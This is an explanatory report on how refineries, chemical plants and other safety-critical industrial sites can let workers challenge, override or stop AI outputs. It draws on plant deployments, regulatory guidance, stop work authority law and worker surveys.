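# Override and Challenge Procedures for AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Industrial Work

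## AI outputs in industrial work and how plants are controlled

Override and challenge procedures for AI outputs are the rules a workplace follows when someone thinks an AI system has made a mistake. They cover how a worker raises the objection, how staff keep the disputed action from taking effect, who decides and by when, and what gets recorded. This report is about safety-critical industrial work in refineries, chemical plants, mines, rigs and factories, where a mistake can release toxic or flammable material or put a person in the path of a machine.

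An AI output, in this sense, is anything an AI system produces that can change what people or equipment do, from advice on a screen to the automatic movement of a valve. Industry already has rules for related problems. Stop work authority, for instance, gives any worker the right and duty to halt work that appears dangerous, and other rules control who may disable a safety device. These rules were written for human work and conventional machines, so they apply to AI only by analogy. How well the analogy holds depends a good deal on where in the plant the AI operates.

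### The layers of control

A process plant makes its product by moving fluids through reactors, columns and tanks, usually day and night. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a plant's controls as a hierarchy with regulatory feedback loops at the bottom. Each loop holds one measurement near a target value, called the setpoint. For example, a sensor reads the level in a vessel, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and an outlet valve opens or closes a little to reduce the difference. The loop can't check its own sensor, so if the reading is false, it will still adjust the valve to that reading.

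Supervisory optimisation sits above the loops and chooses their setpoints. It usually has two parts. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast how a large set of measurements will move together, and coordinates the loops accordingly. Real-time optimisation, one step higher, searches for the operating conditions that make the most money or burn the least fuel. Both keep the plant within its limits only while the model matches the plant.

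HSE's *Control systems*, older guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive still keeps online, describes alarms as alerts to conditions that need timely action or assessment from an operator. An alarm changes nothing in the plant by itself, and too many alarms make the important ones hard to notice. A common industry guideline allows each operator at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady running. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery went from more than two million alarms a month, or roughly 46 a minute across the site, to below 50,000 a month after a clean-up. That is still about one a minute, which meets the guideline only if the alarms are spread across about a dozen operators.

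Control room operators handle what the automatic layers cannot. They diagnose the upset, often from contradictory measurements, and decide whether to correct it or shut down. HSE's rule of thumb is that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a designer may be able to claim one in a hundred. These are planning assumptions for a defined task, such as responding to an alarm. Spotting a plausible but wrong AI proposal when no alarm sounds is presumably harder.

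The last automatic layer is the protection system. When a measurement reaches a set limit, the system trips the plant, which means it shuts equipment down and brings the plant to a safe state, where the hazard is under control. Interlocks, a related device, block actions that could start a hazard, whether a person or the control system attempts them. HSE wants the protection system to be independent enough of the control system that one fault cannot easily disable both.

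HSE also tells designers to treat a failure of the ordinary control system as one of the ways an accident can begin, and to give that system no credit as a defence. They may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years. By that reasoning, designers would treat an AI system in the control layer the same way and give it no safety credit, even if it ran the plant very well.

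Shutting down a plant because an AI output is in doubt loses production, and Alhazmi points out that process-safety incidents concentrate during shutdown and startup. "If unsure, stop everything" is therefore a poor general rule for disputes about AI.

### Six kinds of AI output

AI can feed into any of these layers. How an output takes effect, and above all what happens if nobody acts, matters most to anyone who wants to object to it.

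| AI output | How it takes effect | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person reads it and acts on it | Nothing changes |
| Work order | It joins a job list and a crew carries it out | The job waits on the list |
| Alarm | It draws a person's attention | The plant carries on as before |
| Refused permission | It blocks a job or a command | The job stays blocked |
| Setting change | A new setpoint goes to the control loops | The loops follow the new setpoint |
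| Direct action | The AI system operates the equipment | The action has already happened |

Alarms and refused permissions are usually protective outputs, meaning they exist to prevent harm. Suspending one can create the danger it was meant to prevent.

Evonik Oxeno, a German maker of chemicals built on four-carbon molecules, uses an advisory system in live operations in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* (November 2026), the company used more than a million pre-calculated simulations to build models that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review a recommendation before they adjust anything. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the model in late 2024, though this is a before-and-after comparison and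 other changes may have contributed. Evonik is now developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. Once that runs without a review step, operators will have to intervene to stop a recommendation from taking effect, whereas now it takes effect only if they act on it.

The nearest case for work orders is still being built. Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a Norwegian offshore development with three platforms that it will run from a control room in Stavanger. Gerhard Koch, an executive at the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that the two companies are developing systems to produce prioritised action lists and digital shift plans that account for equipment status, safety constraints and maintenance needs. Humans are to keep final authority. Simpler systems that predict when equipment will need maintenance are already common. BIC Magazine's *AI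 advances take safety to new heights* lists ExxonMobil, Chevron and BASF among the companies using AI for this. It is unclear whether planners at those companies still turn each prediction into a job by hand.

Refineries are already testing and using AI alarms. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a system piloted at the company's Port Arthur refinery in Texas forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the conventional alarms. The pilot covered the delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy residues into lighter products and solid coke. Five events is a small sample, and without a count of false alarms it is hard to judge how often operators would be right to doubt a forecast. Honeywell (2026), the automation company that supplies the system, gives a lead time of five to ten minutes across several pilots. ExxonMobil uses AI software that monitors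 camera footage from its refineries and alerts staff to hazards or risky behaviour.

There is little evidence of AI refusing permission for work. Many sites require a permit to work, a signed authorisation for hazardous jobs such as welding near fuel lines. ToolKitX (2026), a German vendor of electronic permit software, advertises an AI layer that checks work conditions, risk factors and user permissions in real time and catches conflicts. This is a marketing claim with no named plant behind it. It is also unclear whether the software blocks a conflicting permit or only flags it, which makes a large difference to a worker who disagrees.

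Borouge International, a plastics producer, offers the closest example of an AI output that changes a plant setting. Its real-time optimisation system in the United Arab Emirates covers three ethane crackers and 20 furnaces and analyses more than 2,500 parameters a minute, according to *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. Such systems are meant to calculate better setpoints. The report mentions faster decisions but not who, if anyone, approves a new setpoint before the control loops follow it.

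The clearest example of AI acting directly on a plant is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) installed several AI agents for the state oil company Aramco. The agents control the unit that uses an amine solvent to strip acid gases out of natural gas. They learned by trial and error in a simulator of the plant, a method called reinforcement learning. Engineers checked the agents' reliability in the simulator, then handed over the real unit in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the underlying safety and interlock functions stayed fully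 intact.

Fewer manual interventions may well mean a steadier plant, but they also give less practice to the people who would have to step in. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, warn of this loss of manual skill in guidance they wrote with counterparts from five other countries.

### How far plants let AI act without approval

The Fadhili plant lets AI run a core process unit without human approval of each move, which remains unusual. In June 2026, Honeywell announced a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex. Its platform makes both recommendations and automated decisions, and can act on an operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions. The number of decisions that took effect without approval is not public. Alhazmi found that a general-purpose language model can handle plant upsets in simulation with no human in the loop.

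Most of these accounts come from companies selling or buying the technology, which have an incentive to stress autonomy. Timo Lindfors, who runs the networks business at the IT firm Advania, was more cautious, telling the Finnish trade publication ETN that he knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He was talking about the data networks that connect industrial equipment, not about control of the process itself. Before AI goes further, he wants a check equivalent to the second expert who reviews a human's change, and a plan, drawn up in advance, for undoing the change. Those conditions would also suit process control.

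CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners tell operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In its old guidance, HSE calls any learning system in direct control of a process "novel" and says it needs an adequate risk assessment.

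*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), written for Norway's offshore safety regulator, forecast that AI would arrive first in documents and advice, in control functions only in the longer term, and in safety functions not in the near future. Yokogawa announced the Fadhili system ten months later. That system is onshore and in another country, so it doesn't refute a forecast about Norwegian petroleum, but the forecast for control functions now looks too slow. The forecast for safety functions has held up better, since none of the companies above reports handing the trip to an AI system.

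An independent trip is a strong reason to tolerate AI in the control layer, but it does nothing until a measurement reaches its limit. Markussen and colleagues note that software can go wrong without setting off any alarm, for example when an AI system encounters a situation outside its training. People may miss the problem too, particularly if the deviation is small or if they are looking at the same bad data as the software. A wrong output can persist for a long time before a trip, and during that time the only defence is somebody who thinks the numbers look odd.

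### A proposal at 02:10

In a hypothetical case, at 02:10 an AI optimiser proposes raising a reactor's feed from 100 to 108 tonnes an hour from 02:15. The proposal depends on the reactor's level reading, and the operator suspects that the level sensor is stuck.

Until now, 100 tonnes an hour have gone into the reactor and 100 have come out. With a working sensor, the level loop would register the rise and open the outlet valve. If the operator is right and the sensor is stuck, the reading will stay flat, the valve will not move, and the reactor will gain 8 tonnes an hour, or about 130 kilograms a minute. An alarm on the same sensor will stay silent, and the optimiser, which uses the same reading, will not detect that its proposal was a mistake. That leaves the trip as protection, provided it has its own working sensor. If the operator is wrong, the plant forgoes 8 tonnes an hour of extra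 feed for as long as the dispute lasts.

A faulty instrument reading contributed to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, though no AI was involved. According to *Buncefield*, the account by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), a tank gauge stopped registering at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on its reading, so none sounded. The pipeline flow later rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but it was inoperable because nobody had understood that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in place. The tank overflowed at 05:37, and the vapour exploded soon after six, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but staff had not recorded this on the defects log, and the operations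 manager did not know how often it was happening.

The operator in the invented case has a suspicion and five minutes to act on it. Under a formal procedure, the operator can raise a challenge, a recorded objection that obliges someone else to decide. The challenge puts the increase on hold, so the feed stays at 100 tonnes an hour past 02:15. A reviewer, the named person with authority over the question, then releases, changes or cancels the increase by a deadline. The override log records the proposal, the objection, the decision and what the level turned out to be.

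## Ignoring, overriding, stopping and challenging an AI output

The operator at 02:10 could do four things about the proposed feed increase. Ignoring it means not acting on it, telling nobody and doing nothing to keep it from taking effect. Overriding it means replacing or reversing it with a human decision that takes effect at once. Stopping means halting the work or the equipment itself, whatever the AI system proposed. Challenging it means putting it on hold until a named reviewer decides.

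| Act | Does the output still take effect? | Who learns of the objection? | Who decides? | What goes on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Yes, unless it needed that person to act | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Override | No, the human decision replaces it | Whoever reads the log | The person overriding | The output, its replacement and the reason |
| Stop | No, and the rest of the work halts too | Everyone on the job | The person stopping, then whoever approves the restart | The stop and the restart, though not always the output behind them |
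| Challenge | Not until the reviewer releases it | The reviewer and anyone the hold affects | The reviewer | The output, the objection, the decision and the outcome |

Switching off the AI system while conventional control keeps the plant running counts as an override, because a human decision replaces everything the system would have done next. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers disregarding, overriding and stopping, but nothing equivalent to challenging an output.

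If the optimiser sends its setpoints straight to the control loops, ignoring the proposal means the feed rises to 108 tonnes an hour at 02:15. A stop would halt all 100 tonnes an hour of production and shut down the reactor. An override or a challenge would keep the feed at 100. With an override, the operator's decision settles the matter, while a challenge stays open until someone else has reviewed it.

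Overriding can also demand more knowledge than stopping. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only halt a system from people who can change its result. Halting requires only recognising an error, whereas correcting the result requires someone as capable of the task as the machine. An operator who suspects a sensor is faulty can challenge a proposed feed rate without knowing the best one.

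### Levels of intervention and modes of authority

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) offers a finer classification. Herrmann defines an intervention as temporary, with the automatic system taking over again after a set time or event, and calls a lasting change to the system a reconfiguration. The taxonomy covers both continuous control, such as a car that parks itself, and single decisions, such as a warehouse system's order for more stock. It ranks interventions by the mental effort they take, and above all by how much planning they need.

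| Level | What the person does | One of Herrmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts a process or rejects a decision for a while | Parking pauses until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or changes one decision | A driver steers past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current situation | Staff enter a rule that takes certain goods off priority handling |
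| 4 | Makes a change in order to see its effect | A user raises a threshold to see whether that avoids a needless alarm |
| 5 | Changes how the system will treat a future period or type of case | Staff delay some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes and watches for side effects | Staff hold an order until a court ruling, though other deliveries depend on it |

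Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without observing workers, and knows of no complete system of this kind that researchers could study.

Overrides are mostly at levels 2 and 3. Herrmann treats deliberately ignoring a warning as a level 1 rejection, so some disregards are at the same level as a challenge. The level 1 entry for single decisions is close to a hold, because the user rejects the decision and the system resumes when new information arrives or a deadline passes. In Herrmann's account, though, the same user objects, decides and lets the system resume, whereas a challenge involves a second person. The worker's part of a challenge stays at level 1, and the harder planning passes to the reviewer, who may have to work out whether holding one unit's feed will starve the next.

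The taxonomy does not cover stopping. Herrmann contrasts intervention with the emergency stop, which ends a process completely and may require an awkward restart, so people tend to let a doubtful process run. Some truck drivers switch off an automatic brake assistant when it brakes needlessly, then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. Bypassing a protective device in this way raises other problems.

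Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, deal more directly with authority. They propose a layer of software between an AI agent and the robot it operates, with five modes of human authority:

- Approval-required: a person confirms an action before it starts.
- Approval-on-escalation: a person confirms only high-risk actions.
- Interrupt-enabled: a person can pause or stop the action at any time.
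- Takeover-enabled: a person can assume direct control.
- Review-only: a person inspects the action afterwards.

None of these modes is a challenge by itself. The interrupt-enabled mode lets an operator who has doubts pause an action, but nobody then has to decide whether it should go ahead. Approval-on-escalation brings in a decision-maker, but the software's rules trigger the escalation, not the worker. A challenge combines the two, so that a worker's interruption starts the escalation and the action needs approval before it resumes. People with review-only authority can't challenge an action until it has happened.

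### The argument against silent disregard

Ignoring an AI output is the easiest of the four acts, and it leaves no record. The argument against it has four premises, which don't all apply to the same outputs.

An AI output may take effect even if a worker ignores it, as when it changes a setting or issues a work order that another crew picks up. However, advice that only one person can see has no effect unless that person acts on it.

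Another problem is that ignoring an output looks the same as not noticing it. Industrial alarm systems already deal with part of this problem. The OPC Foundation's *Acknowledgeable Conditions*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, separates acknowledging an alarm from confirming it. An operator who sees that a motor is running hot acknowledges the alarm, reduces the load, and then confirms that someone has acted. Confirmation is optional, however, and a system may acknowledge some alarms automatically when the condition clears. Neither step records that an operator saw the alarm and disbelieved it. An operator who acknowledges an alarm and does nothing more may have judged it false or forgotten it. A supervisor would want to check the sensor in the first case and the operator's workload in the second.

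An unreported error also passes to the next shift. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes freed the sticking tank gauge temporarily by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. The defects log didn't show these failures. According to *The Buncefield Incident* (2013), a paper in the journal *Measurement and Control*, their history came instead from shift logs, service reports and an analysis of the gauging system's records. The analogy with AI is loose, since the staff did act on the fault, but someone who works around a bad AI output without reporting it leaves the next shift in much the same position.

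The last premise is that developers learn nothing from an ignored output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. Operators can flag a problem to the developers, but an operator who ignores an output without reporting it gives them nothing to study. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compared an AI assistant's drafts with analysts' final reports in a cyber-security operations centre, and found that analysts had deleted the proposed action in 34 of 108 tickets, including 10 of the 30 findings that the assistant had rated malicious. An operator who ignores a suggested setpoint leaves no such pair of documents to compare.

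Little can be learned from a recorded rejection unless the reason is recorded too. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists five reasons why a clinician may reject an AI recommendation: the clinician may know something the system doesn't, disagree on the same facts, lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry the recommendation out. In the paper's example, 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound treatment because they are unsure how to start it, and a system that learns only from the rejections stops recommending it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues have yet to publish a test of their framework, but all five reasons have obvious counterparts in a plant. For example, an operator might reject a sound setpoint because the unit is short of staff that night.

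The only premise that gives a reason to suspend the output is that it may take effect anyway. The other premises give a reason to tell somebody, and a log entry would often be enough for that.

### When ignoring is reasonable

Some people ignore an output to test it. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an AI warning that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. She lets the pump run, perhaps with a spare ready, to see whether the prediction is right. This is sensible, particularly with a newly installed system, because predictive maintenance often starts out with many false alarms, as Herrmann notes. She might also raise the alarm threshold and check whether past warnings that proved correct would still have sounded.

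She can tell her colleagues about the test and still run it. If she tells nobody, a colleague may replace the pump the next morning and ruin the test, or the pump may fail on a shift that doesn't know about the spare. Herrmann wants workers to document interventions and give their reasons. A short log entry turns her disregard into an override with a planned check and lets other people use the result.

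The objection about time is harder to answer. During an upset, alarms may arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, which the OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions* calls an alarm flood. CISA and its partner agencies warn that false AI alarms add to the operator's mental load and can lead to further mistakes. Filling in a form would add to that load, so the operator should override or stop first and explain later. The control system can automatically record the time, the output and the operator's action, leaving only the reason to add once the plant is steady. A reason written an hour later is less reliable, but acting quickly matters more during an upset.

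Many outputs are also too trivial to argue about. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. If an operator received 40 pieces of AI advice in a shift and challenged half of them, reviewing the challenges at ten minutes each would take more than three hours. People should be free to ignore low-stakes advice without challenging it.

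### Matching the act to the stakes

A plant can meet these objections by sorting AI outputs into three tiers.

| Tier | Which outputs | What a worker who disagrees must do |
|---|---|---|
| Free disregard | Low-stakes advice that only its reader can act on | Nothing |
| Logged override | Outputs whose effects a person can reverse before they do harm | Replace the output and give a reason |
| Full challenge | Outputs that could injure someone, release material or cause damage that is hard to reverse | Raise a challenge, which holds the output until the reviewer decides |

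Anyone who sees immediate danger can still stop the work, whatever the tier. Protective outputs need separate rules. The tiers are a proposal that no published plant trial has tested, but they fit the factors that Gaube and colleagues say determine whether an intervention is feasible. These include how often people must intervene, how much effort it takes, how urgent it is and the risk of intervening wrongly.

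The site should assign the tiers in advance. CISA and its partners recommend clear written procedures for interventions, and an operator with only five minutes shouldn't have to work out which tier applies. The feed increase at 02:10, for example, would be easy to misclassify. It looks reversible because the operator can bring the feed back down at any time. But to do so in time, the operator has to know the reactor's level, and the operator doubts the level reading. The increase therefore belongs in the full-challenge tier.

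It would also be a mistake to set the tier by how much autonomy the AI system has. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the industrial advice of language models, distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory system may only explain and recommend, a supervised one may propose corrective actions for human approval, and a constrained autonomous one may propose actions within a fixed operating envelope. But even a purely advisory system could tell a crew that a vessel is safe to enter, and that advice deserves a full challenge from anyone who doubts it. The framework does have one rule that carries over well, which is that a system's authority may narrow when the evidence gets worse but can't widen on the basis of a model's claim that broader action is necessary. Similarly, a site could move an output to a stricter tier during an upset, but the AI system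 should not be able to move its own outputs to a looser one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI assistant advises clearing a blocked line by raising the pressure in it. One operator thinks the blockage could give way suddenly, ignores the advice and goes on a break. A colleague reads the same screen and follows the advice. The first operator was wrong to ignore it without doing anything further, because someone else could act on it. An override would not have helped much, since no setting had changed and there was nothing to reverse. A challenge could have marked the advice as held on every screen that showed it. Software can enforce a hold on a setpoint, but a hold on advice works only if the colleague reads the mark and respects it. The colleague's acceptance is not good evidence that the advice was sound. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, mostly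 out of habit, and regard her acceptances as nearly uninformative.

An action that has already taken effect can no longer be suspended. Qin and colleagues observe that physical changes "cannot be 'cancelled' symbolically", so the system has to restore safety actively. If the feed had risen at 02:15 and the operator had noticed at 02:45, the reactor would hold four extra tonnes. Returning the feed to 100 tonnes an hour would stop the gain but leave the four tonnes inside. Draining them is a new action with its own hazards, and it may need its own review. The operator should therefore override first, to stop the harm from growing, and then challenge what comes next. The hold has to cover any later proposals that rely on the same level reading, since the optimiser will otherwise keep producing them.

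An output can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a technician checks the reactor at 02:20 and finds that the sensor is stuck, as the operator said, but that the true level is low and the extra feed would do no harm, so the AI system's proposal was acceptable. Misra and colleagues judge the diagnosis separately from the proposed action, so that getting one right does not hide a fault in the other. Under their rules, a proposal that fails the check on its evidence is ineligible, however good its predicted consequences. This strict rule causes little difficulty here, because the reviewer can still approve the increase as a human decision based on the technician's reading, and keep the optimiser's later proposals on hold until someone repairs the sensor. If the log recorded only that the reviewer had released the increase, developers would count the optimiser as correct and the operator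 as mistaken, and the optimiser would go on using the stuck sensor.

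## Who may raise a challenge, on what grounds, and why people stay silent

A review starts only when somebody objects. The operator at the control desk may have doubts, but the people best placed to spot a bad AI output often work elsewhere. A technician in the field can hear a pump running dry while the screen shows normal flow, and a contractor may be working beside a line that an AI system is about to pressurise. Anyone an output could harm should be able to challenge it, as should anyone who knows a fact that makes it look wrong, whoever employs them.

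Some sites give fewer people the authority to stop work. In 2007 a flash fire in a tunnel at Xcel Energy's hydroelectric plant in Colorado killed five workers. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for the North American union's local branches, reprints findings on the fire from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The contract gave Xcel's own employees the authority to stop the job, but not the contractor's crew, who were inside coating the tunnel. The crew might not have used that authority even if they had been given it.

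Under California's 2017 refinery rule, any employee, including contractors' staff, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm, and may recommend shutting a unit down. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may shut it down, and that operator does not need management's permission. Restricting who can order a shutdown makes sense because shutdowns have hazards of their own. A challenge to an AI output only keeps a proposed change from going ahead, so a site can safely let far more people raise one. Someone without a screen could do so by radio, and the control room operator would have to enter the challenge even if he or she disagreed.

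The same rule lets workers report hazards anonymously and gives the employer 30 days to reply. Anonymity would suit a general complaint, such as that the optimiser has been erratic all month, but not a challenge, because the reviewer may need to phone the person within a minute.

### The challenge at 02:12

The operator spends two minutes looking at the level trend and challenges the feed increase at 02:12, three minutes before it is due.

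| What the challenge must state | The operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Which output | Feed to 108 tonnes an hour at 02:15 |
| What seems wrong | Level reading perfectly flat for 40 minutes, sensor may be stuck |
| What harm could follow | Reactor overfills and the level alarm stays silent |

The operator names the output so that it can be put on hold, the suspected fault so that the reviewer knows what to check, and the feared harm so that the reviewer knows how urgent the check is. In this case, the reviewer sends a technician to the reactor. The operator does not have to prove that the sensor has failed.

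If the form took four minutes to fill in, the operator would finish at 02:16, a minute after the feed had gone up. Pressing the challenge button should therefore start the hold, and the explanation can follow. Even a little extra work seems to discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Annotating data is very different from running a reactor, but an operator in the middle of an upset has less capacity for extra work.

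### Stop work authority on US offshore rigs

The closest established model for a worker's objection is stop work authority. Section 250.1930 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires it on oil and gas facilities in US federal waters. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A worker sees an "imminent risk or danger". The rule defines this as any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.
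2. The worker stops the work or declines the task. All personnel have this authority, including contractors, and the company must let them use it without fear of reprisal.
3. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately.
4. The person in charge of the work makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe manner.
5. Work resumes when a designated official decides that the danger is absent or over.

The rule of immediate compliance, under which people comply first and argue afterwards, also suits challenges to AI. But an AI system can't be under a legal duty to obey, so the plant's software has to enforce the hold. The orderly stop should also apply to AI, since freezing a system halfway through a sequence of valve movements could be worse than letting it reach a stable point.

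The danger test fits less well. At 02:12 the operator sees a flat line on a screen and suspects that the sensor is stuck. Even if it is, the reactor would fill slowly, and the trip might still work. The definition of imminent danger has no time limit, so a generous reader could apply it here, but many operators would hesitate. The Chemical Safety Board has criticised the offshore rule on this point, arguing that plants rely on several barriers and that the loss of a critical one should justify stopping work even when no accident is imminent. A level sensor that the optimiser, the control loop and the alarm all depend on is a good example of a critical barrier. A challenge needs a lower threshold than a stop, so that people can use it before a situation becomes an emergency.

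The Board also objected that the offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop work, so a company could blame them afterwards for not stopping it. In Norway, a safety representative may halt work and is not liable for the resulting losses. British offshore regulations likewise impose no duty on safety representatives to use their powers. The Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated workplaces, focuses on the individual's right to refuse. An employee may refuse work on reasonable cause to believe it is dangerous, but not if the refusal would put someone else's life, health or safety directly in danger.

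The Norwegian and British approach is better for AI. A site may reasonably insist that workers who disagree with a high-stakes output use the challenge procedure instead of ignoring it, but it should not punish them for failing to notice a wrong output. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who analysed an accident at Shell's Moerdijk site, found that many companies require operators to intervene without specifying when or giving them the information they need. In her view, such policies serve to blame operators after an accident and do little for safety. An employer that installs an AI optimiser and holds the night operator answerable for all the optimiser's mistakes would repeat this pattern.

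### How much evidence a challenge needs

American courts have disagreed about how sure workers must be before they stop work. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974). In April 1971 a collapsed ventilation structure cut the airflow in part of a Pennsylvania coal mine from 28,000 cubic feet a minute to 11,000. This was still above the legal minimum, but lower airflow lets flammable gas and coal dust build up. Three foremen had recorded no reduction in airflow for the hours after the collapse, and the state prosecuted them for falsifying the records. The company suspended them but reinstated two while the charges were pending, and the miners went on strike.

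The union's contract sent disputes to a neutral umpire, which by implication barred strikes over them. Federal law makes an exception for workers who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". An appeals court held that honest fear was enough, and that miners should not have to defer to an umpire who "is not staking his life on his impartial decision". The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a union relying on the exception had to present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger. Otherwise, it reasoned, judges would have to guess at workers' motives, and anyone who thought a colleague incompetent could walk off the job. Justice Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that the foremen had not contested the charges and that the mine was classified as especially hazardous.

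The reactor operator's challenge would probably fail the Gateway test. A flat trace is some evidence, but a steady process can also produce one, and the technician who could check has not yet left the control building. A rule that required proof before the hold would require the operator to have the result of the check before the check could be done.

The Supreme Court, however, was ruling on a strike that had shut an entire mine with about 550 workers and could have gone on indefinitely, whereas a hold stops one change for as long as the review takes. The dispute over the foremen even included something much like a hold. The district court ordered the miners back to work and kept the two foremen out of the mine until the umpire ruled, without first requiring the union to prove that they were dangerous. The Supreme Court approved because this removed the safety issue while the dispute went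 on. The umpire eventually sided with the company, so the interim protection proved unnecessary, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

Simple arithmetic supports a low bar for challenges. Holding an output is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong is greater than the cost of the hold divided by the cost of letting a wrong output go ahead. In an invented example, if delaying a feed increase by half an hour costs $500 and overfilling the reactor would cost $50,000 on average, the hold is justified when there is more than a 1% chance that the operator is right. For a protective output, the same calculation can favor letting it go ahead.

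Even if a 1% doubt is enough to justify a challenge, operators should still have to give grounds, because they could have that much doubt about dozens of outputs in a shift, and the reviewer can't look into all of them. "Reasonable belief" is a good compromise if it means that the person can point to a specific fact and explain how it could lead to harm, without having to think the output is probably wrong. For example, "The level hasn't moved for 40 minutes" would pass, but "I don't trust this thing" would not.

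General distrust can still be justified. If the optimiser has used bad readings three times this month, the operator can cite that history as a specific fact. Gateway shows how hard it is to separate general distrust from specific evidence, since the miners' fear was partly a general doubt about two men's integrity and partly based on records those men had falsified. A judge on the appeals court feared that workers would become victims of their colleagues' "fancies and whims", but that worry doesn't apply to an optimiser, which has no job or reputation to lose if a challenge is mistaken.

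Objective evidence becomes more important as the dispute goes on. By 02:30 a technician could have read the level at the reactor, and a reviewer who wants to keep the feed down for a week should have more than the original suspicion. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation v. United Mine Workers of America* (1975), the same appeals court, the Third Circuit, declined to apply Gateway to another mine stoppage, partly because there was objective evidence of danger, and the union's safety committee had reported on the areas concerned.

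### What frivolous challenges would cost

Each groundless half-hour hold on the feed increase would reduce the feed processed by four tonnes. Ten in a month would reduce it by 40 tonnes, less than 0.1% of the roughly 72,000 tonnes the reactor processes in that time. The demand on the reviewer's attention is probably a bigger problem. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start releasing outputs out of habit, and the tenth challenge would then do little good. A workforce that opposed the AI system could also challenge all its outputs in protest.

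The coal contract in Gateway dealt with misuse after the event. If the union's safety committee believed there was an immediate danger and recommended clearing an area, management had to comply. Committee members who acted "arbitrarily and capriciously" could lose their seats, and an umpire would settle any dispute over their removal. A plant could take a similar approach by accepting challenges at face value, refusing a repeat challenge to the same output without new information, and disciplining only people who knowingly make false ones. That seems better than requiring more proof from everyone, which would burden honest challengers most.

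### How often people speak up

Too few challenges seem more dangerous than too many. In 2010 the RAD Group, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services, according to the firm's article in the trade magazine Drilling Contractor (2011). Ron Ragain, the firm's executive director, told a conference that 97% of respondents said they had the authority to stop work, yet employees intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw (Drilling Contractor, 2014).

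The survey was online and anonymous, according to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention*, so respondents had little reason to fear answering honestly. But they were reporting on themselves, and may well remember the times they spoke up better than the times they did not. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* reports the result as more than 60% of workers saying they would not speak up. That is a different claim, because the 39% is a share of unsafe acts, and the same worker may object to one and let the next pass.

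Michael Allen, also of the RAD Group, told Safety+Health that workers feared punishment, worried that colleagues would shun them, or knew that another department would have to make up the lost production. He gave no figures for how common these reasons were. Ragain named deference to authority and the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that someone else will act. The United Steelworkers add that workers may have seen management ignore earlier reports, or may have no written criteria for when to shut equipment down.

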